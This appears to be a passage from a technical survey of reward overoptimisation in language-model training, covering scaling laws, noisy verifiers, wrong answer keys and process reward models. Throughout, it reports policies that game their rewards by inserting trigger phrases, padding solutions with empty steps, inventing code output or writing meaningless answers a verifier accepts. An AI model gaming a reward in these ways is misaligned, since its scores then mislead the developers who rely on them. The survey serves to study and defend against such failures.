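The researchers chose both formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

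The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b), with a gain of a² / (4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × e^(a/b − 1)

(A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

| | Best-of-n, a = 0.5, b = 0.1 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.4 |
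|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 0.625 | 1.8 |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

A divergence of 6.25 nats corresponds to n of about 1,400 under the usual best-of-n formula. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples per problem, so the loss would not be observed in any best-of-n test of this reward model.

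The best-of-n formula also shows that reward models with the same peak gain can reach it at very different values of n. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak gain is again 0.625, but it comes at n of about 12. By n = 1,400, where the reward model in the table peaks, the gain has fallen to zero.

To fit the coefficients, the developer can divide each gain by d and plot the result against d for best-of-n or against log d for reinforcement learning. The points should fall on a straight line with intercept a and slope −b. The points with the smallest d are the noisiest and should get little weight.

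Predicting a peak from early checkpoints is risky because the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on a/b. In the example, raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from 20 nats to 7.4, and lowering it to 0.3 moves the peak to 106. The fit works better for summarising a run that has already passed its peak.

### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of reward model, while b fell steadily as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore gave similar early progress but a later and higher peak. This means early training scores may not distinguish a small reward model from a large one, even if scores would collapse much sooner with the small one. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

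More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data made no difference, whereas four times as much new data helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

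Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence was no higher. The penalty kept the policy from moving further, which had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

A strong penalty can therefore hide a bad reward model. If the penalty had stopped the invented run at 8 nats, reward model B would have looked as good as A. A test for overoptimisation needs at least one run per reward model with a weak penalty or none. That run should continue well past the apparent peak.

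The KL divergence at the peak is comparable only between runs that use the same algorithm. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that have no effect on reward. Plotting the oracle score against the proxy reward gives a fairer comparison between algorithms. On that plot, Gao and colleagues' curves for the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

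The formula also suggests how much a developer could gain by retraining the reward model on fresh answers during the run. If k reward models in turn each cover an equal share of the distance, and a and b stay the same, the gain rises by

b × d × log k

In the example, using two reward models instead of one would add about 1.2 at d = 4.5. Gao and colleagues derived this from their law but did not test it.

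### How much gain the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their simplified model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of the answers are relevant to any one prompt. They prove that no method can gain more than

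σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. They also show how to build a dataset and reward model that come within a constant factor of this limit. Roughly, then, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is about 13, so moving the policy beyond 13 nats cannot raise the limit. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats. These figures are not a safe KL budget for a real run, because nobody knows p and a real reward model may start to fail much earlier. The law describes the best achievable result, so it shows no decline when a policy overoptimises and falls further below the limit.

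Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. About a third of the prompts involved coding and 8% mathematics. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for the square root of M.

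This is good evidence that the returns to more data shrink quickly, but it barely separates the first two formulas. With noisy labels, log M even fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root of log M fitted the larger proxies better, by small but statistically significant margins. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, and the benefit may come from the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. They used only best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers that imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

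### Generative judges in online training

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did train policies, on creative writing. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, labelled by readers' votes, and used it as the gold judge. They then trained smaller judges on about 22,000 further pairs labelled by the gold judge. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict (Answer-Only), while others reasoned first (Thinking).

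The researchers trained the policies by online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt at every step and the small judge picks the better one. Every ten steps, they rated the policy with both the small judge and the gold judge, using Elo ratings, which turn wins in pairwise comparisons into a score. This let them check whether a rise in the proxy rating, given by the small judge, reflected a real gain under the gold judge.

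In the run with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, although training was still pushing the policy towards stories the judge preferred. On the usual Elo scale, a fall of 302 means that the final policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the policy at its peak. A policy trained with the same judge before fine-tuning had a lower peak, but its rating at step 460 was higher, at 542.

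The Thinking judges were more accurate than the Answer-Only judges on stored pairs at every size, but across eight matched settings, the ratings of policies trained with them fell by an average of 130 points from peak to final, compared with 60 for Answer-Only judges. With Thinking judges, larger policies also peaked sooner, with an 8-billion-parameter policy peaking at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320. This does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size, which concerned KL divergence rather than training steps.

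Lowering β, the DPO coefficient that sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 380 to 1,122. This fits the view that a strong penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves, though these runs lasted only 260 steps and may have ended before any decline in the gold rating.

All these ratings depend on one gold judge, which also gives only a verdict and so may share the Answer-Only judges' preferences. When a different model compared stories from both kinds of policy, it chose the Answer-Only policies' stories in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated Answer-Only checkpoint began with the same line. A gold judge that rates such a policy highly may have a weakness that the policy has learned to exploit.

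### Gold reward models and checked answers

A gold reward model can score any prompt and label as much training data as an experiment needs, which makes it useful for studying how overoptimisation depends on data and model size. But it may make the same mistakes as the proxy, and then both scores rise while the answers get worse. Checking the answers avoids this problem in mathematics and coding. In *Reward Under Attack*, for example, a policy trained against a process reward model received nearly perfect scores from it while solving less than 4% of the problems. Using a similar reward model as the gold model might not have revealed the failure.

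Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used both kinds of oracle. They sampled 1,024 answers to each MATH-500 problem from each of two policies and had 14 reward models choose among them. After fitting Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results, they summarised each reward model with a single number:

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

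The integrals run from zero to the largest distance from the starting policy. The paper describes f and g loosely, but the published values make sense if f is the gain when the oracle chooses the answers and g is the gain when the reward model chooses them. γ is then 0 when the reward model selects as well as the oracle, and about 1 when it selects no better than chance.

The gold reward model was the one that had done best at best-of-64. Its γ against checked answers was 0.416 for the policy MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, so it missed about 40% of the possible gain. It ranked the other 13 reward models in almost the same order as the checked answers did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but it made nearly all of them look better than they were. For instance, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a γ of 0.307 against the gold reward model and 0.457 against checked answers.

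The results for the second policy, Llama3-8B-Instruct, don't confirm this. For 12 of the 13 reward models, the published γ against the gold reward model is 0.567 times the γ against checked answers, to within rounding. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so one column may have been calculated from the other.

For mathematics and code, the main curve should therefore be based on checked answers. A gold reward model from a different family is useful for prompts without checkable answers, and the developer can first test it on problems with checkable answers.

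### Judging reward model benchmarks by overoptimisation

Recording these curves takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for benchmarks that predict them. The same group had earlier built one for mathematics, RewardMATH, presented in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024). Each problem has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones from various models, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct one above all nine. Random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. According to *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training mathematics models, most reward models score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH, while scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs exceed 95%.

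RewardMATH's project page reports that reward models with higher scores on the benchmark collapsed less in best-of-n tests, while some of the top models on RewardBench collapsed quickly. In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, the gold reward peaked at a lower KL divergence when the proxy was trained on less data. The share of answers checked as correct also rose and then fell.

The older design gave a misleadingly high score to one reward model, oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b. It preferred the correct solution in 95.1% of pairs like RewardBench's, yet its γ was 0.994, so its choices were no better than random. In those pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one, which was usually much longer. The reward model had apparently been choosing the shorter solution, because its accuracy fell to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step.

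Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 16 benchmark designs. The table shows how much of the variation (r²) in γ and in PPO results each of six designs explained for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The last column is calculated from the published scores of the ten reward models they used for PPO with this policy.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Score | r² with γ | r² with PPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
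| One by a person | One by GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | Pair ranked correctly | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Three styles by GPT-4o | Three styles by GPT-4o (as in RM-Bench) | Average over pairs | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Pair ranked correctly | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models (as in RewardMATH) | Correct one beats all nine | 0.94 | 0.67 |
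| Three from various models | Three from various models | Every correct one beats every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | Average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Kim and colleagues recommend making correct and incorrect solutions similar in everything but correctness, comparing several of each, and taking them from many models. Removing the difference in style clearly helps. The benefit of more solutions is less certain for training, since comparing against nine incorrect solutions predicted PPO results no better than comparing against one. They also tried the last design on code, where it predicted best-of-16 results on MBPP+ better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did.

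They warn against making agreement with γ the only goal. The design in the last row agrees with γ less closely than the one above it but predicts PPO results better, even though both use the same solutions. That difference could easily be chance, since there were ten reward models and their policies all scored between 26.0% and 30.2% on MATH-500. But there is good reason to expect such a difference, because the γ in this paper comes entirely from best-of-n, which ignores how the reward model orders the answers below the top one.

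For the same reason, γ is a poor substitute for the training curve. A reward model whose early gains collapse can get a γ of about 1, but so does one that scores answers at random and produces no rise or fall. In the published results, γ is also almost interchangeable with best-of-64 accuracy. Across the ten reward models, the two correlate at −0.997 and explain 75% and 72% of the variation in PPO accuracy, respectively. A developer can therefore get nearly the same information from 64 answers per problem as from 1,024, and use the saved compute to store and test more checkpoints during training.

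## Which reward errors damage training

The share of answers that a reward misjudges is a poor guide to how much the reward damages training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen policy on sums of decimal numbers. The policy reached 85.6% accuracy with a perfect checker and 82.2% with one that also accepted half of all wrong answers at random. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. A developer with a disappointing run therefore needs to know what kind of errors the reward makes as well as how many.

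| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A judge approves one wrong answer in five, whatever it contains | Slower learning |
| Systematic, but beyond the policy's control | The answer key is wrong for certain questions | Limited or gradual loss of accuracy |
| False positive that the policy can learn to trigger | A judge approves any answer with a certain opening | Accuracy stalls or collapses |

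An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability depends on any other property of the prompt or the answer. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that property. Some errors are harmless or even help a particular policy, but a developer can't count on that.

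### How errors weaken the learning signal

Suppose a verifier returns 1 or 0 and its errors are random. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one whose verdicts don't depend on correctness has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards on average than correct ones.

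To see how J affects training, let c be the share of the policy's answers that are correct. The average reward is then the false positive rate plus J × c. Subtracting this from the two average rewards above gives the average advantages:

correct answer: J × (1 − c)

wrong answer: −J × c

With a perfect verifier, the expected advantages would be 1 − c for correct answers and −c for incorrect ones, so random errors multiply both by J. This holds for algorithms that subtract an average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, such as RLOO.

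The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports error rates for two MATH-500 verifiers. The rule-based checker has no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, which gives a J of 0.90. The language-model verifier has 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which gives a J of 0.50. With RLOO, the rule-based checker would preserve nine tenths of the signal, and the language-model verifier would preserve half.

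GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for large groups, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ. Because σ depends on how often the policy is right, the same verifier can preserve more of the signal on some problems than on others.

| Share of answers that are correct | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with the rule-based checker | Gap with the language-model verifier |
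|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |

On the harder problem, the language-model verifier preserves only 31% of the signal, because its false approvals far outnumber the correct answers. A developer training on hard problems should therefore worry more about false positives than J alone indicates.

For a scalar reward model, a developer can calculate a similar gap by subtracting the average score of wrong answers from the average score of correct answers to the same problem, then dividing by the standard deviation of all the scores.

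### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues used J to predict the whole course of training. They treat the answers to a prompt as a few recurring approaches, some right and some wrong. In the simplest case, with one of each, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, p has no tendency to change, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of J affects the speed of learning, but only its sign affects where training ends.

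To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped unit-test verdicts at random and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems, where the policy scored 12.8% before training.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
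| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. The runs were too short to show whether every reward with a positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave that open. Even if every such reward does, a developer with a fixed budget ends up with a worse policy when learning is slower.

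The two rewards with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, or about eight problems. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely explanation. At the starting accuracy, the reward with only false negatives approves 4% of answers, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The reward with only false positives approves 74%, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Dividing J by these standard deviations gives gaps of 1.56 and 0.68. The difference is smaller with groups of eight, because the reward with false negatives often approves no answers in a group, and the policy learns nothing from that group. Assuming every problem is equally hard, the gaps averaged over all possible groups are 0.75 and 0.60.

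Rad and colleagues instead cite their formula for the end of training, but it implies the opposite, that errors disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The formula applies only near perfect accuracy, which these policies never approached.

### How much random error a policy can tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, and it reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. When 50% are flipped, J is zero, and Gupta and Joshi report that the policy learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

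Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. *Mirage or Method?* reports that tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well a model already suits the task, which could explain the difference. The theory also describes average updates, but a real run can drift far from the average and may not recover.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested tolerance of reward errors on MBPP, where each Python problem had three unit tests. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems and measured the share of tests its programs passed on 90 others. In their main experiment, each flip reversed every test result for every answer in a group. At every tested noise rate up to 20%, the average score at two fixed late checkpoints stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without flips.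 At 30% noise, it was 2.0 points lower than without flips. The policy's best score fell by 8 points at 40% noise and 30 points at 50%.

These results make a large loss at 20% noise unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one. The 95% interval for the change at that rate runs from −2.9 to 1.8 points, and it accounts only for variation between training seeds on the same 90 problems.

The kind of flip also mattered. The table shows the best scores with 10% noise.

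| What each flip reversed | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% |
| Every test for every answer in the group | 89.1% |
| One test for every answer in the group | 89.3% |
| Every test for one answer | 86.4% |
| One test for one answer | 85.4% |

The last three settings had only two runs each, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct. Flipping all their rewards together leaves the rewards equal, so the policy doesn't change. Flipping each reward separately with a probability of 10% makes the rewards unequal in 81% of such groups. GRPO then magnifies the differences, and training pushes the policy away from some of its correct answers.

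Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately. For each group of answers, they decided at random whether to mark all the wrong answers correct, and independently whether to mark all the correct answers wrong. If both rates are 30%, the group keeps its original advantages 49% of the time, has them reversed 9% of the time, and loses them 42% of the time because every answer gets the same reward. Swapping the false positive and false negative rates wouldn't change the probabilities of these outcomes, apart from the effect of a fixed penalty for badly formatted answers. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of error is worse, unlike the one by Rad and colleagues, who flipped each answer's verdict separately.

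In all these MBPP experiments, the researchers drew new flips each time a problem came up, so mistakes about a problem could cancel out over repeated passes. A real rule-based checker makes the same mistake every time it sees the same answer, and its mistakes tend to affect several answers to the same question. One study that Gupta and Joshi survey found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight answers, although the difficulty of the questions may explain part of the correlation.

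### Wrong answers in the answer key

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied errors that persist. They started with the wrong labels used by Shao and colleagues, which were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked incorrect. In a sample of 20, Zhu and Kang found eight that were correct but had been marked incorrect because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro, a rule-based checker and a second language model to remove such cases, which made up 16.4% of the dataset.

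The policy trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct labels. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and it grew with the share of wrong labels. When half were wrong, the best of five proposed improvements to GRPO still left the policy more than 3 points below one trained with correct labels.

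A model's own mistakes make especially harmful labels because the model already tends to repeat them. Suppose the answer key for a question is wrong, and a policy gives the correct answer 50% of the time, the key's wrong answer 30% of the time, and other wrong answers 20% of the time. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 60% of the wrong ones. J is therefore 1 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.6, so training favours the mistake. Zhu and Kang found that their policy received 149% more reward with the wrong labels than with correct ones, while its answers became less varied.

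If the answer key is wrong but the policy never gives the key's answer, every answer to that question gets zero and the policy learns nothing from it. *DE-Venus* (2026) makes the general point that a label's effect depends on whether the policy can produce answers that match it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well after the researchers changed 60% of the labels by small random amounts. With 90% changed, the policy did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled problem. When Zhu and Kang replaced every label with a random number, their policy's accuracy fell below its starting level, perhaps because the policy was rewarded only for lucky matches.

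Human errors can damage training just as much. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5% to 12% lower than when trained on the corrected ones.

The studies by Zhu and Kang and by Lv and colleagues report fairly similar losses, although they seem to contradict each other. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points with 40% of questions flipped, and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 with half of the labels wrong. One group considers such a loss tolerable and the other doesn't. Where the results differ more, as with the small losses on MBPP, the type of error can explain the difference. Errors that change from one pass to the next can average out, while wrong labels that match a policy's habits reinforce the same mistakes on every pass.

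### Errors the policy learns to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared these types of error by adding them to a perfect checker for the decimal sums. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with each version of the checker. The table shows the models' accuracy on new sums.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
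| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in the most common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting a common format did little harm because both policies learned to avoid it. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and continued to improve, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

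Training stalled with two kinds of false positive because the policies learned to earn the reward on almost every answer. All answers in a group then had equal rewards, so the policies had nothing to learn from. The "python" trigger was worse because, besides inserting the word, the policies learned to write Python-like code and make up its output instead of calculating.

To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the starting policy's answers that contain the trigger and average the advantages a perfect checker would give them. A positive value means these answers are better than average. They then trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, including these four.

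| Phrase that always earned the reward | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase from bad answers led to collapse, and phrases from good answers led to a stall. The rarer phrase from bad answers did little harm, because the policy got more reward from solving the sums. These patterns come from single runs. Even the rarer phrases appeared in about one answer in 20, so phrases that the starting policy almost never produces could have different effects in a long run.

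A false positive also has to occur reliably for a policy to exploit it. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, neither policy exploited it. A reward that accepted wrong answers within a certain length range was also hard to exploit, and usually only slowed learning.

A checker that makes fewer errors at first can still train a worse model. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, it initially made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides. But OLMo ended up much worse with the one-sided checker, probably because the reward consistently pushed its estimates too high or too low.

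Using the perfect checker for one step in ten largely prevented the stalls, but preventing a collapse required using it for half the steps. A developer who has the resources to run an accurate verifier for only part of the training could try the same approach.

### Verifiers that look better before training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw similar exploitation of a real verifier in mathematics when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reviewed the answers the checker rejected. The language model can accept correct answers that the checker rejected for their unusual format, but it adds a false positive whenever it approves a wrong answer.

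Before training, the researchers tested the language model on answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning it for verification raised its precision (the share of its approvals that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers it approved) from 0.49 to 0.62. But training with the original version produced a better policy. The policy's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3% with the original version, 55.6% with the fine-tuned one and 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone.

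The fine-tuned verifier also failed later in the run. As an independent check, the researchers had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell, because the policy had learned to write meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. The policy eventually collapsed. The researchers would have missed the problem if they had stopped the run at 400 steps.

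The original version avoided this failure even though it was also easy to fool in separate tests, so Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the verifier's flaws. Various studies have shown that language-model judges sometimes approve answers with no mathematical content. A model from the xVerify family, which returns a verdict without writing reasoning, was much less likely to approve such answers. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. It had also scored better than the fine-tuned verifier before training, so high accuracy doesn't make a verifier exploitable, though it doesn't protect against exploitation either.

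Plesner and colleagues found a similar problem in code when they replaced unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked early at 70.4% and fell to 65.2%, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one approved more incorrect results. They did only one training run with each judge.

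### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, propose an audit that could detect such problems before training. In their task, which was outside mathematics and coding, a policy had to cite the features of a request that explained why an access-control system had allowed or blocked it. Only 124,416 requests were possible, so a program could work out the correct reasons and score every explanation exactly.

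The researchers then made flawed versions of the exact reward. They tested each version on explanations of known quality that they had written, including some padded with irrelevant features. They measured its selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. This equals one minus the ranking accuracy on these pairs. They also measured whether it scores explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). In a short trial run, they recorded how often every answer in a group got the same reward.

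A policy with 4 billion parameters was trained for 150 steps with each reward. With the exact reward, its true score rose from 0.73 to 0.84 in one run and to 0.91 in another.

| Flaw in the reward | Selection error | True score after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores padding | 0.208 | 0.64 and 0.67 | The policy cited more and more irrelevant features |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.71 | Nearly all answers got full reward, so learning stopped |
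| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.65 and 0.68 | Noise weakened the signal |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.81 and 0.84 | Little or no harm |

The audit was most useful for a language-model judge. The judge's scores were too high at the start of training, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit the judge. The audit found a selection error of only 0.09 and slight pessimism, which suggested little harm. The policy trained with the judge reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward.

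In these runs, optimistic rewards did more damage than pessimistic ones when selection error and the share of useful updates were equal. But noise could harm the policy nearly as much as padding did, so a pessimistic reward isn't necessarily safe.

The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. Ignoring padding did some damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was more than two standard errors in seven. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore help predict the kind of failure but not its size.

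Arunkumar and colleagues describe verifiers for mathematics and code as exact, but Huang and colleagues found errors that contradict this. A developer could adapt the audit to mathematics by writing correct answers in several formats, almost correct answers, and long solutions with no valid result. The developer would still need to test whether the audit predicts training results in mathematics.

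### Finding the cause of a poor result

After a disappointing run, the developer can use a more trustworthy checker to grade saved answers from the start, middle and end of training, and read some of the answers on which it disagrees with the reward model. The reward model's false positive and false negative rates at each stage help identify the cause.

| Pattern in the saved answers | Likely cause | What to try |
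|---|---|---|
| Error rates stay steady, and regrading the same answer often changes the verdict | Random errors | Combine several verdicts or train for longer |
| Errors cluster on certain questions throughout training | Wrong labels or unsupported notation | Correct or remove those questions |
| False positives rise, and the approved wrong answers look alike | Exploitation | Fix the verifier and restart from a checkpoint before the rise |
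| False negatives fall as the policy adopts an odd format or language | Avoidance of false negatives | Fix the verifier if the new style matters |
| Most groups have equal rewards | Too little signal | Change the problems or use a more detailed reward |

Combining verdicts helps only if the errors are independent. If each of a judge's verdicts has an independent 20% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority of three approves it 10.4% of the time. If the judge always approves the same wrong answers, the majority will too.

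A rise in false positives alone doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the reward model, because wrong answers can become harder to recognise as a policy improves. The developer should look for a feature that the false positives share, then check whether removing it lowers their rewards. With a scalar reward model, the developer can run the same check on wrong answers that score above correct ones for the same problem.

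Wrong labels are harder to find automatically. A question is worth rechecking when most of the policy's answers agree with each other but not with the key, though the policy may be repeating the same mistake. *DE-Venus* describes a method that replaces a label only when the policy's most common answer has stayed the same and become more frequent over recent updates. This reduces the risk of adopting a temporary error, but a policy that is learning the wrong answer could show the same pattern, so a person or a stronger model should check the replacements.

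## Process and outcome reward models in mathematics training

Learned reward models for mathematics can do well at choosing solutions and finding mistakes in stored ones, yet fail when a policy trains on their scores. Policies have learned to pad their solutions, answer a different problem, or stop after one harmless sentence. Many of these failures depend on how the training recipe turns scores into rewards, which tests on stored answers don't measure.

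### Padding a solution for extra reward

In an early study, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on problems with known answers. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues who studied scaling laws.) One run based the reward only on whether the answer was correct, and the others added scores from an outcome or a process reward model.

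| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.9% |
| Checked answer | 30.6% |
| Checked answer and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Checked answer and process reward model, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| The same, with clip | 30.3% |
| The same, with delta | 30.7% |
| The same, with clip and delta | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the checker already determines. The process reward model did serious damage because the policy learned to write many short steps that added nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one published example, the useless steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the whole solution scored 146 points. A correct answer was worth 5 points, so 25 useless steps at 0.20 earned as much reward as solving the problem.

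The clip and delta remedies both limit what a solution can collect. Let p_k be the reward model's score for step k of a solution with K steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η and removes anything positive:

r_k = min(p_k − η, 0)

Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps cost something. Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring scores:

r_k = p_k − p_(k+1) for k < K − 1, r_(K−1) = p_(K−1), and r_K = 0

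In the sum of these rewards, every term except p_1 cancels, so the total does not depend on the solution's length. The last step gets no process reward because the checked answer already covers it.

Suppose a policy solves 3x + 5 = 20 in three steps and then adds two useless ones. The scores are invented, and η is 0.5.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta without padding | Delta with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
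| 3x = 15 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x = 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The answer is 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Done | 0.2 | −0.3 | | 0.2 |
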